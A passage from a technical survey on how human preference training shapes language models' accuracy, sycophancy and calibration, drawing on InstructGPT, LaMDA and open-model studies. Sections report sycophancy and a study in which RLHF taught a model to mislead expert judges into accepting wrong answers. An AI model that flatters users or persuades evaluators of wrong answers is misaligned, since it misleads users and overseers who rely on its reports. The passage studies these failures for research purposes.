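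Raters' preferences also differed between datasets. Responses with flippant jokes won more often on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less often in HH-RLHF. PRISM participants gave lower ratings to models that asserted definite opinions on controversial topics, and even lower ratings to models that declined to express any. Merging several datasets therefore combines conflicting preferences about what makes an answer engaging, and the reward model gets no information about which setting each preference came from.

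The study has a large gap on factual accuracy. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, because correctness might dominate raters' choices on them. They also think the numerical representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness at all. Style is therefore prominent in their results partly because of the questions they kept. They caution that the features may not have caused the raters' choices.

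*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) included factual correctness among the traits it compared with human votes. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged which answer in each of 10,000 Chatbot Arena pairs showed more of a given trait. Each trait's strength is its agreement with the human votes beyond chance, multiplied by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on that trait. More structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater length 0.16, followed by factual correctness at 0.11 and confidence at 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05.

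Formatting can have a higher strength than correctness even if voters care more about correctness, because strength also depends on how often the answers in a pair differ in each. Suppose that 85% of pairs differ in formatting and voters choose the better formatted answer in 60% of those pairs. Agreement beyond chance is then 0.2, and multiplying it by 0.85 gives a strength of 0.17. Now suppose that only 16% of pairs differ in correctness, but voters choose the more correct answer in 85% of them. Agreement beyond chance is 0.7, and the strength is 0.11. These invented numbers reproduce the published strengths, although the voters follow correctness far more closely than formatting when the answers differ in it. Findeis and colleagues also relied on a language model to judge which answer was more correct, and its judgments may be biased towards confident or well-presented text.

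For training, though, the overall strength may matter more than what voters care about. If many more pairs differ in formatting than in correctness, a reward model gets much more training in recognising good formatting than in recognising correct answers.

### What raters say they value

Before they started, PRISM participants rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average, just below helpfulness at 89.6 and well above creativity at 69.8.

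Chen and colleagues tested whether people who considered a quality more important also rewarded it more in practice. They found no reliable relation on average when they measured the quality by a feature of the text. But when they measured it by how other participants had perceived each model, people who cared about a quality tended to favour models that others thought strong in it. For accuracy, this means they favoured models that seemed accurate to other participants, whose perceptions are only as reliable as their ability to judge accuracy.

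For some datasets, raters explain each choice. For HelpSteer3, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, every rater wrote a justification of 10 to 50 words. The number of justifications that mention correctness may not reflect how much weight raters gave it. A rater may sincerely write "more accurate" about an answer that seemed accurate because it was long and detailed.

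The PRISM data suggests this concern is real. Participants' reasons for choosing an answer were associated with how well they thought it performed on the quality they named (a standardised association of 0.55), but hardly at all with the actual difference in length (below 0.05). Movva and colleagues found that written explanations in another dataset, Community Alignment, matched at least one of the features active in the pair of answers 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from the inactive ones. The explanations are informative, but they describe the rater's impression and omit much of what may have produced it.

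### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to endorse what the user says or wants to hear when it should disagree. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants, and other researchers often cite it as evidence that raters prefer answers that agree with the user. If so, human feedback would encourage models to repeat users' factual mistakes.

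Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strong the preference for agreement is. They had a language model score how far each answer agreed with a claim the user had made. The model also judged whether the claim was valid, since agreeing with a correct statement is not a fault. On 299 examples, its judgment of whether the agreement was inappropriate matched that of the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

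| Dataset | Preferred answer agreed more | Both agreed equally | Preferred answer agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. This preference was often strongest where agreeing was appropriate. For valid factual claims, where the more agreeable answer was also the more accurate one, the margin was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

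When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment raters leaned against it by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of raters may partly explain the difference. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas Community Alignment recruited people in five countries for a project about differing values. But the prompts and answers also differed, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the raters.

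These results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter them. They don't rule it out, because training with a low β can turn a small preference in the labels into a large one in the model. In separate experiments, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found other sources of inappropriate agreement. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised it by about 7 percentage points across 14 models, without further training. They also trained a small model with GRPO on scores from an automatic judge. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness than when they played those values down. Both experiments controlled what the models received, so they provide stronger evidence of cause than the preference data.

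### Confident wording and missed errors

Unlike the studies described so far, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) controlled how the answers were written. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions about style for summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. They then compared the factual errors they found themselves with those that crowdworkers marked.

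Using separate instructions, Hosking and colleagues told the model to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. The crowdworkers saw each prompt and its answers, but not these style instructions. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers to estimate the true error rate, and left out responses in which the model refused to answer.

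| Style requested | Answers crowdworkers marked as false | Answers Hosking and colleagues marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The authoritative answers contained about twice as many errors as the cautious ones, yet crowdworkers marked fewer than a third as many errors in them. Even if every mark was right, crowdworkers caught at most about 9% of the errors in authoritative answers and 57% of those in cautious ones. In the earlier illustration with a penalty of 3, a detection rate of 9% would leave the model better off always guessing. The same pattern held for errors that contradicted the user's own text, which crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of authoritative answers and the careful check found in 19.3%.

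The exact ratios are uncertain. If the 300 answers were spread evenly over the five styles, each figure in the right-hand column is based on at most 60 answers. The people who did the careful check also knew what the study was about, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that these checkers' judgements are not strictly unbiased.

Because Hosking and colleagues set the style themselves, their experiment supports a causal claim that the earlier analyses can't. Asking a model to sound authoritative made its errors harder for raters to find. Confident wording may not be the only cause, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, which gave raters less to check. A stricter test would keep the claims fixed and only add or remove the hedges.

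Hosking and colleagues also found evidence that a poor overall impression of an answer makes raters more likely to judge it false. They sometimes showed raters an answer that the model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, yet raters marked them as factually wrong more often than answers that fitted the prompt. Asking for separate scores on accuracy and relevance evidently doesn't guarantee that raters will judge them separately.

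The study also had one group of crowdworkers score the overall quality of 900 answers from 1 to 5, by whatever standard they liked, while another group marked ten types of error in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the predicted overall score the most. Factual errors and contradictions of the prompt lowered it much less. Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single preference score under-represents factuality. But the later experiment suggests that the second group missed most of the factual errors. If so, its factual-error marks would predict the overall scores poorly even if the first group cared a lot about truth, and the low weight of these errors may reflect failure to detect them as much as indifference to accuracy.

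Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The cause is unclear, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command models at the same level of quality. They treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models differed in many other ways.

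### Judging a model before and after RLHF

A better way to test the effect of RLHF is to compare a model with its own earlier version, as Wen and colleagues (2024) did in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They applied RLHF to a language model and recruited experts through universities and the freelancing site Upwork to judge whether answers from each version were correct. The tasks were QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, and APPS, a set of programming problems. A program can check answers to both, so the researchers knew when the judges were wrong.

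The researchers looked at whether people's approval rose more than the model's correctness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly before training and 52 after, while judges accept 60 of its answers before and 75 after. Almost all of the 15-point gain in approval would then come from persuading people, so the approval rate alone would greatly overstate the improvement.

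They also measured the false positive rate, which is how often people accept a wrong answer, using only questions that both versions got wrong. RLHF might correct the obvious mistakes and leave the subtle ones. People would then accept a larger share of the remaining errors even if the model's answers to those questions had become no more convincing. Using the same questions for both versions removes most of this problem.

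Wen and colleagues report that RLHF made the model more misleading on both tasks, an effect they call "U-Sophistry", short for unintended sophistry. Because the two versions differed only in the RLHF, the study gives much stronger evidence that the training was responsible than a comparison of Llama 2 with Command does. It gives less evidence about which features of the answers misled people, who might have responded to confidence, detail or an argument built around the wrong conclusion.

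Neither QuALITY nor APPS tests whether a model invents facts from memory. In QuALITY, the evidence is in the passage, and in APPS, the judge has to work out whether a program does its job. Both also require a yes-or-no verdict on a single answer, whereas most preference data comes from comparing two. The mechanism still carries over, because rewarding approval encourages both correctness and persuasiveness, and persuasiveness may be easier to learn.

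### How far better conditions can help

One objection is that much of this evidence comes from people working quickly and without specialist knowledge. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 60 pence to check a pair of answers for errors, at a median rate of over £13 an hour. That works out at less than three minutes to read a prompt and two answers and look for at least seven types of error in each. Workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google but had little time to do so.

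In a slower check, the researchers found between about two and eleven times as many factual errors as the crowdworkers did, depending on the style. A careful reader could therefore have caught most of the errors that crowdworkers missed. The comparison can't separate the effects of time, knowledge and motivation, since the two groups differed in all three.

Clearer instructions may help too. Hosking and colleagues found that raters who worked through a checklist of errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than did the scores of raters who saw no checklist. The checklist may have made them take accuracy more seriously. But the same people marked the errors and gave the overall scores, so a single good or bad impression could have influenced both.

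Experts seem to favour longer answers slightly less than non-experts do. Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two non-experts judged each of 10,000 pairs of answers. The preference for longer answers had a strength of 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, and 0.37 in both sets from non-experts. Both groups judged the same answers, so differences in the material can't explain the gap, but the experts may have differed from the non-experts in pay or effort as well as knowledge. The analysis didn't measure whether the experts caught more errors.

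HelpSteer3 combines several of these improvements. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed software engineering experience. Wang and colleagues encouraged all raters to check claims with a web search but banned the use of language models. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3, and the researchers kept only the three judgements closest to each other. They report an agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, but they calculated it after this filtering had removed much of the disagreement.

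That filter removes careless ratings, but it could also remove the most careful ones. Suppose three raters prefer a fluent answer, with scores of −2, −2 and −1, while two others look up its central claim, find that it is false and give scores of 2 and 3. The filter discards the scores from the two who checked. If the three closest scores are more than two points apart, it discards the whole pair. High agreement after such a filter shows that the labels are consistent, which is useful for training a reward model, but not that they are right.

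Some evidence suggests that the labels are good. Reward models trained on HelpSteer3 scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better answer, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, a similar test, both about 10 points above the best earlier results. But the dataset is also more than four times the size of its predecessor, with longer conversations and new types of task, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from qualified raters or web searches.

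Wen and colleagues' judges were experts, and RLHF still made the model better at misleading them, which is a reason not to expect too much from expertise alone. The model also changes in response to raters' judgements, so if raters get better at catching clumsy errors, training will leave the errors they still miss.

Developers can also correct labels after collecting them. Movva and colleagues identified Chatbot Arena pairs in which voters had chosen a harmful answer over a refusal, and reversed the labels on 1,000 of them. A reward model trained on the original votes chose the safe answer in only 8.9% of test cases, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on the corrected labels raised this to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other abilities such as mathematics and following instructions. Since only the labels changed, this is clear evidence that a small number of bad labels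 can make a reward model much less safe, and that correcting them can undo much of the harm. Factual errors would be harder to correct this way, because a false date, unlike a refusal, is usually hard to recognise from its wording.

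## Models trained on one overall human judgement

Raters miss many factual errors but catch some, so a model trained on their choices could still become more accurate. The best-known test of this is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3 and described in 2022. It is far weaker than current models, but OpenAI published scores for each stage of its training, so we can try to tell which stage produced which improvement.

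### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as raters, choosing people who did well on a screening test. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The raters wrote example answers for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, they ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues then trained the language model on 31,000 prompts using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives.

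An invented detail affected training only if it changed an answer's place in the rankings. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when ranking answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Raters could therefore prefer a polished summary with one invented detail during training but reject it in the evaluation. This made the evaluation demanding, but we can't learn from InstructGPT what the same raters would have taught a model if they had put accuracy first in training.

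The labels were also noisy. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time, and to save money, OpenAI had only one rater judge most comparisons. OpenAI set β at 0.02, which is low enough that training can greatly amplify small biases. If raters choose one answer over another 52.5% of the time, its reward is 0.1 higher, and at the theoretical optimum, training would multiply its odds relative to the other answer by about 148.

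### What raters liked about the result

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They preferred even the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the largest GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data had much the same preferences. Raters also preferred InstructGPT to the largest model trained by SFT alone in about 73% of comparisons, so learning from rankings improved considerably on imitation alone.

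InstructGPT also followed instructions better. It more often kept to explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, and less often failed to attempt the right task. It still struggled with requests that combined several constraints, such as one for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

Ouyang and colleagues didn't score interestingness separately. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts, so lively writing probably affected the overall preference judgements, but there is no way to tell how much.

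Raters can also make a model more cautious if they are told to reward caution. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility about what can be known, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When they asked it what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. By contrast, raters in the public datasets of the previous section tended to mark hedging down. Raters' instructions may therefore matter as much as their own preferences.

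### Which step made the answers more truthful

InstructGPT made up information in 21% of its answers to closed-domain tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is the usual evidence that human feedback reduces hallucination, but GPT-3 had no fine-tuning, so the comparison measures the combined effect of SFT and preference training.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the announcement of the models, makes it possible to separate the two. OpenAI gives these results, which combine all three model sizes:

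| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT alone | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-domain hallucination (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

InstructGPT's hallucination rate is 17.2% in the announcement and 21% in the paper, both more than twice the rate after SFT alone. The evidence suggests that imitation produced the whole reduction in hallucination and that preference training then undid part of it.

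One reader of Goldberg's essay replied that SFT did better only for the largest model. The combined figures don't show whether this is true, but if the three sizes count equally and SFT was no better for the two smaller ones, it must have been at least 28 percentage points better for the largest. That would be an even more serious problem, since the largest model was also the most capable.

There are still reasons to doubt that preference training caused the increase. Preference training didn't start from the SFT model used in the comparison. Ouyang and colleagues trained the comparison model for 16 passes through the example answers and chose the version that the reward model scored highest. InstructGPT started from a model trained for only two passes, with some pretraining text mixed in. That difference could have caused some of the extra hallucination. The sample was probably small too,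 because summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied text made up less than 9% of the prompts used for the reward model.

Length could also explain the gap. Raters recorded only whether an answer contained a hallucination, so a longer answer had more chances to contain one. If each claim had an independent 2% chance of being invented, an answer with four claims would contain an invention 7.8% of the time, and one with nine claims 16.6% of the time. If preference training roughly doubled the number of claims per answer, the hallucination rate could have risen this much without any change in factual precision.

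TruthfulQA, where the models wrote their own answers instead of choosing among options, gives nearly the opposite result. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, whereas the results section, which cites human grading, calls the improvement small but significant. When automatic graders scored the answers, the gain depended heavily on the model's size and the version of preference training. The table gives the share of answers they judged both true and informative. The last column is for the released version, whose preference training also included pretraining text for reasons the next part explains.

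| Parameters | GPT-3 | SFT alone | Preference training | Preference training with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 19.3% | 26.7% | 52.4% | 28.5% |
| 6 billion | 18.6% | 25.3% | 57.4% | 46.4% |
| 175 billion | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |

For the largest model, SFT produced true answers 51.5% of the time, but almost half of them were uninformative. Preference training without pretraining text raised the share of true answers to 75.5%, and nearly all of them were informative. False answers therefore fell from 48.5% to 24.5%, and more abstention does not explain the drop. Prompting this model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain reduced false answers further, to 12.1%, but only 38.2% of its answers were then both true and informative.

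Schulman argues that imitation teaches a model to guess when the person it copies knows facts the model hasn't learned, which helps make sense of the two results. In a closed-domain task, the facts are in the prompt, so copying a careful human summary doesn't require the model to make unsupported claims. Imitation should work well there, and it did. On TruthfulQA, where a model has to rely on memory, preference training helped much more. That fits Schulman's prediction but only weakly supports it, because the questions test popular misconceptions rather than obscure facts.

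### The alignment tax

Preference training made InstructGPT worse at some tasks that its customers' prompts rarely covered. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax", meaning performance that a developer gives up to make a model behave as people want. The following scores are for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

| Task | GPT-3 | SFT alone | Preference training | Preference training with pretraining text |
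|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD v2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reasoning about details in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing how a scene continues (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The SQuAD result is directly relevant to accuracy because the model is prompted to answer from a background passage, or to reply "Not in background" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The score measures overlap with a short reference answer, so a model would lose points for inventing answers, but also for giving the right answer in a chatty sentence. The fall of almost 18 points therefore probably overstates the loss of accuracy.

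OpenAI's remedy was to keep practising the original skill of predicting text. During preference training, it added a second goal:

γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

γ sets the weight of this goal, and OpenAI used 27.8. Each update pushes the model towards answers with a higher reward and towards predicting ordinary text well. The change made little difference to raters' preferences and recovered most of the losses in the table.

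A stronger KL penalty didn't work as well. In the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, but the lost performance on SQuAD and DROP didn't recover and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's answers to training prompts, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range of language.

The remedy was incomplete. Without worked examples in the prompt, the largest model's DROP score fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2 for the released version. The score was already down to 15.8 after SFT, so learning from preferences wasn't the main cause.

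Mixing in pretraining text protected general ability but also reversed part of the gain in truthfulness. It cut the smallest model's TruthfulQA score from 52.4% to 28.5%, and the largest model's from 75.2% to 68.9%. Raters' overall preferences barely reflected this loss. Perhaps training on ordinary web text revived some of the misconceptions that the benchmark tests.

### Confidence after preference training

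A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. Base models, which have had only pretraining, are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training can make their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 became the standard reference for this finding. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI for the result that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

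A model can become more accurate while its confidence becomes less reliable. Suppose a model answers only when its confidence is above 75%, and training raises its accuracy on a group of questions from 60% to 65% but its confidence from 60% to 90%. The model used to abstain on these questions, but now it answers all of them and gets 35% wrong.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation. Pretraining and SFT reward a model for matching the distribution of its training data, which tends to produce calibrated probabilities when the model can predict what kinds of answer it is likely to give. RLHF and DPO have a different goal, so the theory doesn't predict calibration after them, though it doesn't rule it out. The earlier example with β at 0.1, in which a 55% preference among raters became an 88% probability in the model, shows how the mismatch can arise.

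*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) supports this with a controlled experiment. It trained copies of one small model, Qwen3-4B, with SFT, GRPO or DPO on identical data from seven benchmark tasks. After SFT, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy was only 3.4 percentage points. A correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one 87.9% of the time after SFT, compared with 80.9% after GRPO. DPO followed a similar pattern to GRPO. Since the data came from benchmark tasks, biased raters can't fully explain overconfidence. The result is also encouraging because SFT restored calibration in a model that had already been through reinforcement learning.

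### General preference data in open models

OpenAI's raters had detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested what happens when developers use a public preference dataset, HH-RLHF, instead. They trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters by SFT on the dataset's preferred answers. They then applied PPO and DPO separately, each starting from the same SFT model.

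Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average across the models and both methods. This appears to be a relative change, since Li and colleagues also describe the decrease as slight. If so, a model that scored 40% would fall to 30%, not far above the 20% to 25% expected from guessing among four or five options.

SFT accounted for most of the fall, so the result is weaker evidence against preference optimisation than the headline figure suggests. OpenAI's raters wrote the example answers for SFT themselves. Li and colleagues used HH-RLHF, in which a language model wrote the answers and raters only chose between two of them. Li and colleagues' models therefore learned to imitate answers that raters had preferred to one alternative, whether or not those answers were true.

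The models failed to recognise morally wrong actions 56.8% of the time before training and about 40% afterwards. But they became more than twice as likely to agree with stereotypes about groups of people, again mainly because of SFT. Li and colleagues suggest that the helpfulness data taught the models to agree with users. So general preference data can improve one property that raters care about while making others worse.

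### Later studies that separate imitation from preferences

More recent open models come with a saved version from each stage of training, which allows a cleaner comparison. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores for two of them. OLMo-2 rose from 38% before fine-tuning to 45% after SFT and 47% after DPO. Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, rose from 41% to 50% after SFT, then slipped to 49% after DPO. SFT brought most of the improvement for both models, and DPO changed little. OpenAI found the reverse when InstructGPT wrote its own answers.

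The choice of preference data affects whether DPO raises or lowers the score. In *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a small OLMo-2 model scored 42.1% after SFT. Separate DPO runs on five public datasets then gave scores between 41.6% and 44.4%, and only the dataset of code preferences lowered the score. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) found notable gains from DPO in versions of Llama 3.1. The changes are too small, and the benchmark too flawed, to conclude that DPO generally makes models more truthful. On a different test, Chaduvula and colleagues found that standard DPO increased hallucination in several open models.

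In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked instead at errors a model makes with great confidence. They asked each saved version of Tülu 3 the same 22,267 short factual questions and counted an answer as confident if the average probability of its tokens (words or parts of words) was at least 95%. Tülu 3's final training stage is reinforcement learning with a program that checks whether answers are correct.

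| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number of confident errors | Errors as a share of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 6.5% | 0.3% | 63 | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 258 | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 621 | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 24.6% | 3.8% | 852 | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, but much of that increase came from the model being confident more often. The last column, calculated from the two columns before the count, is a better measure of the damage. Before fine-tuning, about 4% of the confident answers were wrong, roughly as expected for answers given a probability above 95%. After DPO, 12% were wrong. The deterioration began with SFT and continued through DPO and reinforcement learning.

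These numbers don't show that preference training made the model wrong more often. A model could give the same false answer at every stage, with a probability of 40% at first and 96% later, and only the later answer would count. Huang and colleagues' accuracy figures don't show whether errors became more common either, because the figures are hard to reconcile. For Mistral-7B, overall accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction tuning, while accuracy on each of the two sets of questions rises.

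Still, overconfidence can make hallucinations harder to catch. The safeguard that Kalai and colleagues tested relies on a model giving different answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Huang and colleagues found that these differences distinguished right from wrong answers reasonably well in base models, but hardly better than chance in instruction-tuned models, which often repeated the same false answer.

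They also isolated the effect of DPO by continuing to train an instruction-tuned Mistral model on 3,000 preference pairs. A language model labelled the pairs, so this tests the method rather than the judgement of human raters. The Mistral model made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight. Its accuracy fell from 47.6% after the first pass to 43.8% after the eighth.

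The DPO loss helps to explain why long training is risky. For a pair with only one label, widening the gap between the preferred and rejected answers always lowers the loss, so no gap is ever large enough. Huang and colleagues tried capping the gap, with a lower cap for prompts on which the starting model was uncertain. After eight passes, the capped version made 1,559 confident errors and kept its accuracy at 47.6%. Some of the harm from preference training therefore depends on how hard developers push the model towards the labels.

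## Models trained on separate human ratings for each property

InstructGPT's raters ranked whole answers, so OpenAI couldn't tell how much a lively sentence or an invented detail had affected the rankings. A developer can instead ask raters about each property separately. Google did this for LaMDA, a family of chatbot models with up to 137 billion parameters, and unusually, it made interestingness a separate target. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google collected ratings of quality, safety and groundedness. Among replies that make claims about the outside world, groundedness is the percentage whose claims are supported by an authoritative source.

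### How LaMDA's raters labelled replies

Raters judged the three parts of quality in a fixed order. They first said whether a reply made sense in the conversation. If it did, they said whether it was specific to what the user had written. If it was also specific, they said whether it was interesting, meaning that it would probably catch someone's attention or arouse their curiosity, or that it was unexpected, witty or insightful. Replying "Me too" to someone who loves Eurovision makes sense but isn't specific. Telling someone to throw a ball by picking it up and throwing it is specific but dull, whereas explaining how to grip the ball and swing the arm might be interesting.

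A "no" at any step counted as "no" for the steps after it. Five raters judged each reply, and at least three had to say yes. Google added the later steps because making sense is too easy a standard. Thoppilan and colleagues mention a program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok", and still scores 70% for making sense.

The instructions also told raters to mark a reply as not making sense if it was factually wrong. A reply therefore couldn't count as interesting if most of its raters noticed it was false.

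For safety, people held 8,000 conversations with the model, some natural, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke it. Other raters checked the replies against a list of objectives, including avoiding misinformation that could cause harm. Besides applying labels for groundedness, raters looked up the model's claims with a search tool in another 4,000 conversations and rewrote its replies to match what they found.

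### How LaMDA chose a reply

LaMDA writes several candidate replies and then predicts how raters would label each one. It discards any whose predicted safety falls below a threshold and ranks the rest by

3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability of a "yes". The user sees the reply with the highest total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks about a sculptor. A plain reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.10, so it scores (3 × 0.95) + 0.60 + 0.10 = 3.55. A reply with a surprising anecdote has probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.50, so it scores higher, at 3.85. If the anecdote is false, and raters would notice often enough to cut all three of that reply's probabilities by a fifth, its score falls to 3.08, below the plain reply's.

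All three probabilities fall together because of the order in which raters judged the replies. If the predictions were perfect, the only possible scores would be 0, 3, 4 and 5, and being interesting could not make up for an error that raters noticed. If raters had judged each property independently, a false but interesting reply could still have earned the point for interest. But the order does not protect against errors that raters miss. If they missed the error in the anecdote, it would keep its score of 3.85 and win.

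Google used the predicted ratings to choose among finished replies and to select 800,000 good turns, from 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, for LaMDA to learn to imitate. This is not RLHF, although *Appropriateness is all you need!* (Kempt, Lavie and Nagel, 2023) describes it as reinforcement learning. Ranking also changes the probability of a reply less than RLHF can. Picking the best of 16 candidates, the number that Thoppilan and colleagues used for the pretrained model, can make a particular reply at most 16 times as likely. RLHF with a β as low as InstructGPT's can in theory raise an answer's odds far more.

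### Where LaMDA's gain in groundedness came from

Thoppilan and colleagues report results for the largest model before fine-tuning, after training on the quality and safety ratings, and after further training to use a search tool. In this table, "informative" means the share of all replies, including those without factual claims, that make claims a known source supports.

| Measure | Pretrained | Quality and safety training | Search training added |
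|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | 80.2% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| Specific | 49.8% | 77.1% | 79.0% |
| Interesting | 15.8% | 23.2% | 25.7% |
| Safe | 88.0% | 94.6% | 95.2% |
| Grounded | 57.9% | 67.9% | 73.2% |
| Informative | 41.3% | 50.5% | 62.3% |

LaMDA finished with higher scores on every measure than it started with, so it became both more interesting and better grounded. Raters still found only about a quarter of its replies interesting. They found a smaller share of other crowdworkers' replies interesting, but Thoppilan and colleagues point out that those crowdworkers had little incentive to be interesting.

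LaMDA learned to search by imitating the raters who had researched and rewritten its replies. It drafts a reply, writes search queries, reads the results and revises the draft. In one conversation about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA wrote in its draft that she had helped to inspire Miró, but Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne held her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. After searching, LaMDA replaced the invented claim with a true one, that she had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture. The revised reply was arguably no less interesting.

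The search tool can't account for the whole gain in groundedness, though, because 10 of the 15.3 points came before LaMDA had learned to search. One likely reason is that raters had marked replies they knew to be wrong as not making sense, so the ranking score penalized such errors. The safety objective on misinformation and the imitation of selected dialogue may also have helped, but the published results don't separate these effects.

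Dividing the informative share by the grounded share gives the proportion of replies that made factual claims. This was 71% at first, 74% after the quality and safety training, and 85% with search. The share of all replies with unsupported claims fell from 30% to 24% after that training, and to 23% with search. Search mostly added supported claims, which improves what is called coverage in longer answers, and did little to reduce the number of errors a user would see.

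The table also can't show whether the interesting replies were accurate, because Google measured interestingness on one set of conversations and groundedness on another.

### Separate rewards for relevance, facts and completeness

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used separate ratings in RLHF. They trained T5-large, a small language model, to answer questions from passages in the prompt, so the factual errors they counted were closed-domain hallucinations. Raters marked the exact words that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and those that were wrong or unsupported by the passages. They also noted any important information that was missing.

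Wu and colleagues trained a reward model for each of the three types of error. The relevance model splits sentences at commas and semicolons and scores each part +1 or −1. The factuality model scores each whole sentence +1 or −1, and the completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The standard weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

One example is an answer about boiling water at high altitude. Its first sentence wrongly says that water takes longer to boil there, and its second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature. A single preference score would penalise the whole answer. With separate rewards, the wrong sentence gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 and the correct one gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, so training can discourage the first and keep the second.

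The next table gives the reward models' own scores on 948 test questions. In the last three rows, only the weight on relevance changes.

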